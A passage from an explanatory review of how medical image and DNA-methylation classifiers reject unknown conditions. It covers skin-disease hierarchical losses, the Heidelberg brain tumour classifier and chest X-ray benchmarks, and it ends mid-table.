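An unknown disease may look a little like several extra conditions without looking much like any one of them. For example, a version of the rash model with three known conditions and six extra ones might give the lymphoma patient raw scores of 2 for eczema, 0 for psoriasis, 0 for ringworm and 1 for each extra condition. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 29% for eczema, 4% each for psoriasis and ringworm, and about 11% for each extra condition. Eczema is by far the most probable single condition, but the six extra conditions add up to 63%, so a model that rejects cases when this total exceeds 50% would reject this one.

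A background class could also reach 63%, but its one output would need a raw score of about 2.8, and its one set of weights would have to cover both the blisters of shingles and the burrows of scabies. Separate outputs give each condition its own weights, so p(out) can be high for any of several different patterns.

The hierarchical loss requires a diagnosis for every extra case, so a hospital with photographs marked only "other" could train a background class on them but couldn't use the hierarchical loss as it stands.

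### How the methods compared

The table gives the AUROC for separating the 26 known conditions from the 65 unknown ones. The figures for the background class and the full hierarchical loss come from networks that started from BiT-L, a model pretrained on a very large collection of everyday photographs.

| Method | Trained on extra conditions? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | No | 0.681 |
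| Softmax threshold | No | 0.721 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.729 |
| Background class | Yes | 0.756 |
| Separate outlier classes, no coarse loss | Yes | 0.783 |
| Full hierarchical loss | Yes | 0.794 |
| Mixed ensemble | Yes | 0.830 |

The full loss gained 0.073 over the softmax threshold. Training on the extra conditions as one background class accounts for 0.035 of this, giving each condition its own output for 0.027, and the coarse loss for the last 0.011. Setting λ to zero removes only the coarse loss, so 0.062 of the gain remains. A team with labelled rare cases could get that much from an ordinary classifier with an extra output for each rare condition, as long as it adds up the outlier probabilities. Prabhu and colleagues had not tried this design on their simulated patients.

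Outlier exposure barely improved on the softmax threshold. The background class beat it by 0.027, the same ranking as on the simulated patients. The Mahalanobis score did worse than the softmax threshold, as it had in Roady and colleagues' test on unseen ImageNet categories.

### Pretraining, accuracy and ensembles

Guha Roy and colleagues repeated the comparison with four kinds of pretraining. Two used labelled everyday photographs, from ImageNet and from the much larger collection behind BiT-L. The other two used no labels. SimCLR learns by matching altered copies of the same image, and MICLe extends this by matching different photographs from the same patient's case.

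| Pretraining | Background class | Full hierarchical loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.747 | 0.770 | 0.023 |
| BiT-L | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.038 |
| SimCLR | 0.752 | 0.772 | 0.020 |
| MICLe | 0.767 | 0.788 | 0.021 |

The hierarchical loss helped in every case. Pretraining mattered almost as much, since a background class with MICLe (0.767) nearly matched the hierarchical loss with ImageNet (0.770). The often-quoted gain of 0.038 from the hierarchical loss is its largest, achieved with BiT-L, and about 0.02 is more typical.

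With some of these starting points, the hierarchical loss lowered closed-set accuracy. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, a later method for medical datasets with many rare classes, suggest that training on outliers can do this because the network uses part of its capacity to separate known cases from outliers. That leaves less for fine distinctions between known classes, especially the rarer ones. The hierarchical loss may add to the problem because the network must also learn to distinguish 68 extra conditions, with about 16 training cases for each. A clinic would have to decide whether better rejection is worth more misdiagnoses among the common conditions.

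The mixed ensemble reached 0.830 by combining networks with different pretraining and different losses, some with the hierarchical loss and some with a background class. Roy and Ren report that it was better than an ordinary ensemble, whose members share one design, at both rejecting unknown conditions and diagnosing known ones. Networks that learned from different material are less likely to make the same mistake about the same rash. The ensemble scored 0.036 higher than the best single network, about the same gain as the new loss gave with BiT-L, but it has to run every photograph through several large networks.

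### How many extra conditions are enough

Guha Roy and colleagues also trained the model with fewer extra conditions.

| Extra conditions in training | 0 | 17 | 34 | 51 | 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.721 | 0.731 | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.794 |

The first 17 conditions added 0.010, the next 17 added 0.043, and the last 17 added 0.007. With 34 extra conditions, the hierarchical loss did better than a background class trained on all 68. Because the last gain was small, doubling the number of extra conditions again might not help much.

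Adding conditions also adds cases, so these results don't show whether a hospital should collect images of more diseases or of more patients with each disease. Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, varied the number of cases per disease. They trained networks on cross-sectional scans of the retina to recognise healthy eyes and three forms of age-related macular degeneration. Three other eye diseases were out of scope. With four training scans of each, a network with a background class for them reached an AUROC of 0.935. A network trained to give the same scans evenly spread probabilities reached 0.800, and one trained without them reached 0.706.

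These scores look much better than those for skin, but Araújo and colleagues tested this background class on new patients with the same three diseases that supplied its extra cases. The Google model, by contrast, had to reject diseases absent from its training data.

Their background class also did poorly at a task that looks easier, recognizing when the input was an ordinary photograph of the back of the eye instead of a cross-sectional scan. The AUROC of its background probability was only 0.671, while a score based on the angle between a case's features and the average features of each known class reached 0.992 on the same network. The Google model's summed outlier probability is similar to the background probability because it comes from outputs trained only on diseases, so a service using it might need a separate check for unsuitable images.

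### What a 61.4% error means

An AUROC of 0.83 leaves a lot of overlap between known and unknown cases. The mixed ensemble had a false positive rate of 61.4% at a true positive rate of 95%, but Guha Roy and colleagues never define which group is positive. Their rejection score rises for unknown cases, which suggests that unknown cases are positive. However, they treat known cases as positive in another measure, as do Anudeep and Sundaresan when they define this error rate.

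The two readings would have very different consequences. The table applies each to 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have an unknown condition.

| Outcome | If known cases are positive | If unknown cases are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases rejected, out of 800 | 40 | 491 |
| Unknown cases given a known diagnosis, out of 200 | 123 | 10 |

Under the first reading, the model rarely refers patients with common conditions to a clinician, but it misdiagnoses most patients with rare ones. Under the second, it detects almost every rare condition but also refers most patients with common ones.

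The ambiguity matters more for choosing a threshold than for judging the model. If the scores of known and unknown cases formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.83 would imply an error of about 62% under either reading. The two columns would then describe a lenient and a strict setting of the same model, and the model would need close supervision at both.

### Putting a price on mistakes

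To compare such settings, Guha Roy and colleagues gave each kind of mistake a cost.

| True condition | Model gives a known diagnosis | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 |

A needless rejection carries half the penalty of a misdiagnosis because the patient is at least told to seek further advice. On the test set, the proposed system had a lower estimated penalty than the background-class baseline at every threshold.

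If the model's probabilities are reliable, these penalties imply a rule for when to reject a case. If q is the probability that the case is out of scope, rejecting it has an expected penalty of 0.5 × (1 − q), because rejection is a mistake only if the condition is known. Any diagnosis has an expected penalty of at least q. Rejection therefore has the lower expected penalty whenever q is above one third, even if only one known condition is plausible. When q is lower, uncertainty between the known conditions can still justify rejection, as in Chow's rule.

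The setting with the lowest total penalty also depends on how often the model confuses known conditions with one another. In the example of 1,000 patients, before counting misdiagnosed known cases, the penalty is 0.5 × 40 + 123 = 143 at the lenient setting and about 256 at the strict one, compared with 400 for rejecting everyone. But the lenient setting accepts 760 known cases and the strict one only 309, so more known cases can be misdiagnosed at the lenient setting. If the model misdiagnoses the same share of accepted known cases at both settings, the strict one has the lower penalty once that share exceeds about 25%.

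Roy and Ren describe the costs as simplifications meant to approximate the effect on users' trust. The costs don't measure harm to patients. Diagnosing a rare cancer as eczema has a cost of 1, the same as diagnosing a harmless rare rash as eczema. A hospital could substitute its own costs, which might change how two models rank.

### High-risk conditions and darker skin

Guha Roy and colleagues also compared the methods across conditions of different risk and patients with different skin types, and they report gains over the baselines. These comparisons cover what the cost table leaves out, but some groups are very small. Only 64 cases were high-risk, and only 18 of the unknown cases came from patients with the darkest skin types.

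With 18 cases, each one changes the false acceptance rate by 5.6 percentage points. If a model wrongly accepted 4 of the 18, its false acceptance rate would be 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 48%. An AUROC of 0.80 measured on 18 unknown cases would have a margin of error of at least 0.12. Even if all 64 high-risk cases were unknown, the margin for that group would be at least 0.06.

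The gain from the hierarchical loss was 0.038 or less, so it would be hard to detect in either group. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise than these margins suggest, because both models tend to do poorly on the same cases. But the results can't rule out that the model is substantially worse at rejecting unknown conditions on dark skin.

### Later work on the same idea

The hierarchical loss is hard to use elsewhere mainly because it needs labelled extra cases. *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) keeps the separate outlier outputs and the summed probability but drops the labels. Its network has a chosen number of reject classes, such as 30 for a dataset with 100 known classes. At each training step, it assigns each outlier image to the reject class with the highest score for that image, then trains on that assignment. Similar outliers can end up in the same class without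 being labelled.

On everyday photographs with many rare known classes, *EAT* raised AUROC by an average of 2.0 percentage points over the previous best method. Wei and colleagues also dispute Vaze and colleagues' suggestion that a classifier with high closed-set accuracy will automatically be good at rejection. The Google results give this objection some support, because the hierarchical loss improved rejection even where it lowered closed-set accuracy.

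*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Long-tailed and Fine-grained Skin Lesion Images* (2022) takes another approach to the shortage of cases, blending training images from the less common known classes and representing classes by typical examples, called prototypes. It reports better rejection of unknown conditions with no loss of accuracy on known lesions. Krumpl and colleagues later found that blending images can make known and unknown classes harder to separate on ImageNet, so the benefit may depend on which classes are blended or on the use of prototypes.

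Anudeep and Sundaresan tested *EAT*, several related methods and their own method on medical images. They left out the hierarchical loss, saying newer methods had improved on it. For every method that needs outliers in training, they used everyday photographs from ImageNet instead of rare diseases. Their own method combines a background class with a separate in-or-out classifier, which is similar to the coarse loss. On photographs of the retina, it separated known diseases from everyday photographs perfectly, but its AUROC for eye diseases missing from its training data was 0.599, compared with 0.587 for *EAT*. On ISIC skin images with moles among the unknown conditions, ordinary outlier exposure did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.448.

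The retinal model had only 846 training images, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 0.794 from Google's much larger skin dataset. Still, the pattern fits Dhamija and colleagues' finding that extra classes help most when they resemble the known ones. The comparison omits the hierarchical loss and the rare diseases it was designed for, so we can't conclude whether newer methods would beat the loss when labelled rare cases are available.

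Photographs of skin diseases remain difficult for newer models too. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* trains its model on artificial unknown cases instead of real extra conditions, and tests it on the Skin40 dataset as well as ISIC images. On Skin40, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.703 without its main components, but its false positive rate at the 95% setting was still 74%.

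## Brain tumours: a DNA methylation classifier that returns "no match"

Since 2015, pathologists at Heidelberg University Hospital have used chemical marks on DNA to help diagnose tumours of the brain and spinal cord. Their classifier gives a tumour a score for every type on its list and returns "no match" if the highest score is too low. In *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* (2018), Capper, Jones and colleagues count about 100 known types, from growths that surgery alone can often cure to cancers that respond poorly to any treatment. For many of these types, pathologists who examine the same tissue disagree about the diagnosis. They are also under pressure to assign every tumour to a recognised type, even when it fits none well.

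The marks are methyl groups, which attach to DNA almost exclusively at CpG sites. Methylation of a gene's promoter, the region that controls it, silences the gene (*Methylation Profiling in Diffuse Gliomas*, 2022). Different kinds of cell silence different genes, and a tumour keeps much of the methylation pattern of the cell it grew from but adds its own changes. A laboratory can measure several hundred thousand sites at once, even in small or old samples.

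Capper and colleagues collected 2,801 reference samples in 91 classes, with at least eight samples in each. Eighty-two of the classes are tumours and nine are control tissue, such as normal brain. The team formed the classes by grouping similar methylation profiles, so the classes don't always match the tumour types defined by the World Health Organization (WHO). Five had no WHO counterpart. The team also saw signs of several other rare types but had too few cases to include them, so the list of classes was incomplete from the start.

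### From votes to a calibrated score

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 10,000 decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions about whether methylation at one site is above a certain level, ending in a vote for one of the 91 classes. The developers built each tree from a random sample with eight draws per class, so that common tumours would not dominate. For each question, the training procedure chose the best of 100 random sites from the 10,000 most informative ones. The trees therefore rely on different sites and tend to make different mistakes.

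The share of trees that vote for a class is its raw score. Raw scores are hard to compare because a class with close relatives may lose votes to them even when it is the right answer. Capper and colleagues therefore fitted a second model, a multinomial logistic regression, which computes a constant plus a weighted sum of the raw scores for each class and then applies softmax to get probabilities, called calibrated scores. *Methylation array profiling of adult brain tumours* (2019) explains that if the calibration is perfect, 90% of the tumours that score 0.9 for a class belong to it. But Capper and colleagues fitted the calibration only to samples from the 91 classes, so a tumour of an unlisted type can still score 0.9, as with any softmax confidence.

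Some classes are so closely related that confusing them rarely affects treatment, so the developers grouped these into families and added up the scores within each family. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, with scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for six subclasses. No subclass reaches 0.9, but the family score is 0.93, so the classifier can report a glioblastoma. Pathologists accept the leading subclass because its score is at least 0.5.

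### How the developers chose 0.9

Capper and colleagues set the threshold by cross-validation. They divided the reference samples into three parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other two. When each family was counted as a single class, the highest-scoring class was correct for 2,769 samples and wrong for 32. They then compared how well different thresholds separated the correct predictions from the wrong ones.

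| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.836 | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 93.8% |
| 0.958 | 82.7% | 100% |

The developers wanted few wrong matches, which favoured the strictest threshold, but everyday samples tend to score lower than carefully selected reference samples, so they compromised on 0.9. Under Chow's rule, this corresponds to counting a wrong match as ten times as bad as a rejection. On the reference samples, though, a threshold of 0.9 rejected the same 30 of the 32 wrong answers as 0.836 did, and about 90 more of the right ones.

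All 32 errors involved tumour types the classifier was trained on. The threshold was therefore designed to catch confusion between known types, and the calculation doesn't provide a false acceptance rate for unknown ones. The developers could have estimated that rate by leaving one class at a time out of training and counting how many samples from the omitted class still scored above 0.9.

### Results on new tumours

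Capper and colleagues next tested the classifier on 1,155 new tumours, which pathologists diagnosed in the usual way without seeing the methylation results. Fifty-one samples (4%) were unsuitable, mostly because they contained too little tumour or too little tissue. The table shows the results for the other 1,104.

| Result | Tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match that agreed with the pathologists | 838 | 76% |
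| Match that led to a new diagnosis | 129 | 12% |
| Match that disagreed, with no resolution | 10 | 1% |
| No match | 127 | 12% |

When a match disagreed with the original diagnosis, the team re-examined the tissue and did further genetic tests. In 129 of 139 such cases, they changed the diagnosis to fit the match. The new diagnosis raised the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it is, in 53 patients and lowered it in 39. Five other centres used the classifier on 401 tumours and changed 12% of diagnoses, with individual centres ranging from 6% to 25%.

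The series had an unusually large share of rare and difficult cases, so a typical hospital might see fewer changes. The team re-examined only the disagreements, so a tumour that both the pathologists and the classifier had misidentified would count as a confirmed diagnosis. The 10 unresolved cases, about 1% of all matches, are therefore a minimum estimate of how often a match was doubtful.

### What a "no match" can mean

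A tumour may get no match because its type isn't on the classifier's list. Melanoma was the only cancer spreading to the brain from elsewhere that the 2018 version covered. Capper, Stichel and colleagues report that other such cancers usually scored below 0.5, and that the score was most often for a tumour of the choroid plexus, the tissue that produces the fluid around the brain.

A listed tumour can also get no match if the sample contains too little of it. Some brain cancers grow into the surrounding tissue, and a sample from their edge may be mostly normal brain. The laboratory then measures a mixture, which lowers the score for the tumour and often raises the score for normal brain to around 0.3. Faulty processing, poor-quality DNA or an unusual form of a familiar disease can also distort the profile. Medulloblastoma, a childhood brain cancer, is among the best-represented tumours in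 the reference set, but a rare form with a mutation in the IDH1 gene may score only 0.4 to 0.7.

It isn't possible to tell from the score which of these has happened. Suppose a sample scores 0.6 for dysembryoplastic neuroepithelial tumour, a slow-growing tumour that is usually benign. The sample could contain this tumour mixed with a lot of normal tissue, or it could be a related type that nobody has yet defined. It might not be a tumour at all, since Capper, Stichel and colleagues have seen scores of 0.3 to 0.8 for this class in samples of focal cortical dysplasia, a malformation of the brain's surface.

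Pathologists therefore look for evidence outside the score:

- They compare the patient's recorded sex with the sex predicted from the DNA, to detect swapped samples.
- They inspect a plot of gained and lost stretches of chromosome, which the same test produces. A very noisy plot suggests a technical fault, and they repeat the test.
- They return to the microscope to estimate how much of the sample is tumour. If there is little, they may accept a lower score, provided that the tissue and the chromosome changes fit, or consider another biopsy.

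If the sample is good and contains plenty of tumour, the Heidelberg team would probably accept a score as low as 0.84 when no other finding contradicts it, and would generally ignore scores below 0.5. They treat scores between those two values as clues. For instance, if a tumour scored 0.75 for a type that often has a BRAF mutation, they would sequence that gene. If the tumour still fits no type, they can label it "not elsewhere classified" and run the data again when a new version of the classifier comes out.

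### How often hospitals get no match

Three groups have published results for the 2018 version using the same cut-offs. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* (Drexler, Brembach and colleagues, 2024) covers patients who had surgery in Hamburg. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* (2022) covers children in Sweden. *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches in a glioma-enriched FFPE stereotaxic biopsy* (2026) covers small samples that surgeons took with a guided needle.

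| Series | Tumours | 0.84 or higher | 0.3 to 0.84 | Below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 1,481 | 82.5% | 12.9% | 4.6% |
| Swedish children | 240 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| Needle biopsies | 232 | 61.6% | 28.9% | 9.5% |

At a threshold of 0.84, the same classifier would reject 18% of the Hamburg tumours and 38% of the needle biopsies, and at 0.9 it would reject 44% of the needle biopsies. Diseases the classifier wasn't trained on probably don't explain such a large gap, since most of the needle biopsies were from gliomas, a common group of brain tumours that it covers well. A more plausible explanation is that small samples often contain little tumour. In some papers, "no match" means only a score below 0.3, which makes rejection look much rarer than it does at 0.9.

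Drexler and colleagues found that the Hamburg samples scoring below 0.3 contained less tumour than the others. Compared with tumours scoring between 0.3 and 0.84, they also came from younger patients and more often from operations after radiotherapy. The amount of DNA made no significant difference.

Rejection was also associated with delays in treatment. Doctors took a median of 17 days to decide on treatment when the score was below 0.3, compared with 9 days when it was between 0.3 and 0.84. Among patients with glioblastoma, those with scores below 0.3 began post-surgical treatment about 10 days later than the others, and their median survival was 12 months, compared with 16 months for those with a match. Drexler and colleagues regard this as an adverse effect of failed classification. But the group had only 22 patients, and five of their samples came from tumours that had returned after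 treatment, so these patients may have been sicker to begin with. Either way, it makes sense to advise doctors to plan treatment early, instead of waiting for a match, if the surgical and microscope findings suggest glioblastoma.

### New tumour types among the rejected cases

Several rejected tumours that resemble one another may be evidence of an undiscovered disease, though a single one gives little information. Capper and colleagues plotted the 1,104 new tumours together with the reference samples using t-SNE, a method that places similar profiles close together on a map. Matched tumours mostly landed among the reference samples. Rejected tumours often landed at the edge of a class or in a separate place, frequently next to one another.

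Two of the rejected tumours, which grouped together, came from girls. Under the microscope they looked like glioblastomas or embryonal tumours, which are fast-growing cancers of immature cells. Both had many extra copies of the same small stretch of chromosome 6, a stretch with five protein-coding genes, including PLAGL1. No other tumour in the study had this change. Poor-quality DNA or a shortage of tumour cells would be very unlikely to produce the same change in two patients.

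Four years later, Keck, Sill and colleagues (2022), in *Amplification of the PLAG-family genes—PLAGL1 and PLAGL2—is a key feature*, described a new tumour type defined by extra copies of PLAGL1 or the related gene PLAGL2. *PLAG1 fusions extend the spectrum of PLAG(L)-altered CNS tumors* (2023) reports that about 85% of reported cases are in children. Doctors had first diagnosed these tumours as sarcomas, medulloblastomas, high-grade gliomas and other types. The classifier now includes the new type.

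A public website made such discoveries possible on a larger scale. Hospitals upload their data for a free classification and can agree to share it for research. By October 2024, the site had analysed more than 160,000 profiles, many of which matched none of the original 91 classes. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how the developers repeatedly mapped the accumulated profiles, looked for new clusters, and then checked them against genetic tests, tissue and patients' medical details. One type they found this way, the diffuse glioneuronal tumour with oligodendroglioma-like features and nuclear clusters, entered the WHO classification in 2021.

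A cluster alone doesn't show that a group of tumours is a distinct disease. Sill and colleagues therefore label each class by the strength of its evidence, from types identical to WHO types down to groups supported only by a cluster in the map. A 2026 review, *Imaging diagnosis of adult-type diffuse gliomas in the era of WHO CNS5*, describes proposed criteria for adding new types to future WHO classifications. These include a distinct clinical picture and characteristic genetic changes as well as clustering.

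### Version 12.8 and other successors

Version 12.8, which Sill and colleagues describe, has 7,495 reference samples and 184 subclasses. The subclasses are grouped into classes, families and superfamilies, and the classifier adds up the scores at each level. A tumour that it can't assign to a subclass may therefore still get a confident result at a higher level. The recommended threshold is still 0.9, applied to the family score. In cross-validation, version 12.8 identified the correct subclass for 95% of samples.

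Sill and colleagues compared the two versions on 97,213 samples that scored at least 0.7 for a subclass in version 12.8. The older version reached 0.7 for only 82% of them. This difference doesn't fairly measure how much rejection has fallen, because the comparison includes only samples that version 12.8 accepts. It leaves out any tumour that the old version accepted and the new one rejects, and it includes the new version's training samples.

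Nearly a quarter of the 17,464 samples that only the new version accepted were glioblastomas or IDH-mutant astrocytomas, types that the old version already covered. The improvement therefore came from more examples of existing classes as well as from new ones.

Drexler and colleagues found that version 12.8 did less well on difficult cases. They ran it on the 69 Hamburg tumours that had scored below 0.3. It suggested a class for 46 of them, but only 6 scored above 0.84, so a hospital using that threshold would still reject the other 63.

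Sill and colleagues think that few entirely new, clearly distinct types remain undiscovered, because the number of new classes has levelled off. They estimate that collecting ten cases of a typical rare subclass takes 2.9 years at 1,236 tumours a month, or about one case per 4,300 tumours. At the same monthly rate, a type ten times rarer would take 29 years. They acknowledge that low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented in the data, so types more common there could also be missing. Researchers are also still subdividing known types. *PLAG1 fusions define a third subtype of CNS embryonal tumor* (2025) adds another form of the tumour that Keck and colleagues described.

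The classifier began as a research tool. A spin-off company, Heidelberg Epignostix, has offered it for diagnosis since 2022, according to the German health-industry portal Gesundheitsindustrie BW. MNP-Flex, trained on the same reference samples as version 12.8 of the classifier, works with data from several sequencing methods. *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* (2025) lists separate classifiers from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and the US National Cancer Institute.

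### Confident matches that are wrong

The classifier can give a high score for a tumour class to a sample that contains no tumour. Capper, Stichel and colleagues found that scar-like tissue growing near a tumour sometimes scored above 0.9 for a rare tumour of infants. They now disregard high scores for that class unless the patient is an infant with a tumour in the expected part of the brain.

The classifier can also make the opposite mistake, matching a tumour that has no class of its own. Pineocytoma, a tumour of the pineal gland, is an extreme case of a near unknown. Its methylation profile is so close to that of the normal gland that the developers could not create a class for it. The 2018 version usually returned no match for these tumours but sometimes classified them as normal pineal tissue.

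*Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* (2026) compared the Heidelberg classifier with the one from the US National Institutes of Health on samples from 96 children, 11 of whom had brain lesions that were not tumours. Both classifiers occasionally gave such lesions a confident tumour label. Checking a result with a second classifier may therefore not catch the error, especially if both classifiers' reference samples have similar gaps.

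A nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far a tumour lies from the reference samples, might flag some of these errors for review. In the t-SNE map by Capper and colleagues, the 10 matches that conflicted with the final diagnosis often lay at the edge of a class or away from all of them, even though each had scored at least 0.9 on the classifier. However, t-SNE distorts distances, and ten cases are too few to set a threshold. The nearest-neighbour score would also not help with pineocytoma, which lies close to normal tissue. For now, the main safeguard is the pathologist. *CIMPACT-NOW update 9* (2025), a set of expert recommendations, advises doctors to interpret a methylation result together with the patient's scans, medical history, tissue and other genetic tests.

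## X-rays and other scans: benchmarks and the methods designed for them

The brain-tumour classifier gives each sample at most one diagnosis, but a chest X-ray may need several. A patient can have an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and a broken rib at the same time. Many X-rays also show no disease. X-ray models therefore often have a separate output for each disease, giving the probability that it is present. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the model can give every disease on its list a low probability.

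This avoids one problem with softmax, but low probabilities for every listed disease could mean either that the patient is healthy or that the patient has a disease the model was never trained on. Rejecting all such X-rays would send every healthy patient to a clinician, so the model has to distinguish healthy patients from those with unfamiliar diseases.

### Unknown diseases reported as "no disease"

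*CheXseen* (Shi, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem with CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The known conditions were three common ones, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The unknown conditions were oedema, partial lung collapse, lung lesions, fractures, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and a group of other diseases of the lung's lining.

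They trained four models. The control learned only to tell diseased X-rays from healthy ones, and the other three also learned to name diseases. The first of these three learned all nine conditions. The second was trained on the same X-rays but learned only the three known conditions and "no disease". The third learned the same labels as the second, but its training data left out every X-ray showing any of the six other conditions, so those conditions were truly unknown only for this model.

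The first experiment tested whether the models could tell diseased patients from healthy ones. AUROC here is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased X-ray as more abnormal than a random healthy one.

| Diseases in the X-ray | Learned all nine | Saw all nine, learned three | Saw only three | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| Unknown only | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.937 | 0.961 |
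| Both | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The model trained on only three diseases did worst when a patient had only unknown ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to report such patients as having no disease. Their results support a weaker claim, since an AUROC of 0.937 is still high and the paper doesn't report how many patients a model would miss at any threshold. If the scores of healthy and diseased patients formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of healthy people would miss about 30% of the patients with only unknown diseases. The model trained on all nine conditions would miss about 22%, so much of the difficulty comes from the diseases themselves. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper estimates the gap between these two models at 0.035, while their AUROCs differ by only 0.020.

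Even a modest rise in this error matters, because a result of "no disease" can end the search for a diagnosis. If a model mistakes a pneumothorax for a pleural effusion, a doctor who checks the X-ray for fluid has a good chance of noticing the air. If the model instead reports no disease, a hospital that uses it to sort X-rays may put this one at the back of the queue or send the patient home, and a pneumothorax can become life-threatening within hours. A wrong finding can also cause harm through needless tests or treatment, but it brings the patient to someone's attention.

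The model trained on X-rays of all nine conditions, but with labels for only three, separated the other six conditions from healthy X-rays as well as the model trained with all nine labels did. Its training data didn't name those six conditions, but it did mark their X-rays as something other than "no disease". A hospital could therefore keep X-rays of unlisted diseases in its training data and label them only as abnormal. Like a background class, this approach doesn't require a diagnosis for each extra case. The model could then reject an X-ray when it assigns low probabilities to "no disease" and to every listed disease.

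In their second experiment, Shi and colleagues found that the models could still detect known diseases in a test set that also contained the unknown ones. For pleural effusion, the AUROC was 0.958 for the model trained on only three diseases and 0.956 for the one trained on all nine. For consolidation, the figures were 0.909 and 0.910, and for cardiomegaly 0.886 and 0.863. So the presence of an unknown disease doesn't seem to stop a model from detecting a known one. The patient may still be at risk if a doctor treats the effusion and doesn't look for a second disease.

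In the third experiment, Shi and colleagues used 200 X-rays labelled by radiologists to fit a small second classifier to a trained model's internal features. The classifier predicted whether any of the six unknown diseases was present. On 500 new X-rays, using features from the model trained on only three diseases, it had an AUROC of 0.870.

That result is useful for a hospital with a few labelled cases, but it doesn't show how well the detector would identify unknown conditions in a clinic, because the same six diseases appeared in the 200 X-rays and in the test. The model's internal features also added little. A detector that used only the model's final outputs, for "no disease" and the three known diseases, reached 0.851. Those outputs contain no direct information about fractures or pneumothorax, so the detector probably relied on general abnormality and on diseases that occur together,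 such as oedema and an enlarged heart. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between diseases may have affected their results.

### A comparison across skin, chest and eye images

Recognising that an X-ray is abnormal is much easier than recognising that the abnormality is new. Ge and Wang tested the harder task on magnified images of skin lesions, chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, and retinal photographs with 17. For each image type, they trained a network on some of the conditions and tested it on three kinds of unknown: other conditions from the same collection, images from the other two medical fields, and everyday photographs.

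They compared four methods. OpenMax and ODIN both adjust the outputs of a trained network. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with a different random part switched off each time, averages the softmax probabilities, and rejects an image if the highest average is low. Open long-tailed recognition (OLTR) stores a centre for each known class during training and weakens the network's response to an image that is far from every centre.

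Ge and Wang repeated each test with three different numbers of unknown conditions. The table averages the three AUROCs.

| Known conditions | Unknown images | OpenMax | ODIN | Monte Carlo dropout | OLTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Other skin conditions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Chest | Other chest diseases | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Retina | Other retinal diseases | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
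| Skin | Other medical fields | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Chest | Other medical fields | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Retina | Other medical fields | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Skin | Everyday photographs | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Chest | Everyday photographs | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Retina | Everyday photographs | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Every method performed close to chance on unseen chest diseases. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known cases, the networks also accepted 88% to 95% of the unknown ones. Cao and colleagues had found similar results for unseen diseases on chest X-rays. Ge and Wang blame the labels, which a program extracted from radiologists' reports, and the variable location of lung diseases, which can appear almost anywhere in the image. The networks also did poorly on the closed-set task, with F1 scores below 0.48 on the chest data, so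 they may never have learned what the known diseases look like.

The figures near 0.2 are stranger, because they mean that with OpenMax or ODIN, the chest model usually scored a photograph of skin or of an everyday object as more familiar than a chest X-ray. Ge and Wang suggest that the network ignored colour because colour doesn't help distinguish lung diseases. These two methods would do worse than chance at catching wrongly uploaded images, although a simple check for colour would catch many of them.

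OpenMax had the best average for unseen diseases in the same field, though its lead was narrow for skin and chest. OLTR did best when skin or chest models were given images from outside their field, but ranked last for the retina in all three scenarios. Some results also depended heavily on which conditions were known. When the chest model was given images from other medical fields, the AUROC for Monte Carlo dropout was 0.26, 0.85 and 0.59 in the three versions of the test. Monte Carlo dropout also took 20 times as long per image as ODIN. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary softmax threshold, so we can't tell whether any of the four methods improves on one.

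### Do rankings from everyday photographs carry over?

*OpenMIBOOD* includes a softmax threshold and 23 other post-hoc scores. It has three benchmarks, each with its own classifier. The first classifier distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes in images of breast cancer tissue, and its near unknowns are cells from other cancers, some of them in dogs. The second identifies the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and its near unknowns are other operations and instruments. The third distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition. Its near unknowns are scans showing strokes or tumours, and CT scans from the same study as the MRI scans used to train the classifier.

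The table gives the AUROC of eight of the scores for near unknowns.

| Score | Tissue cells | Surgical instruments | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
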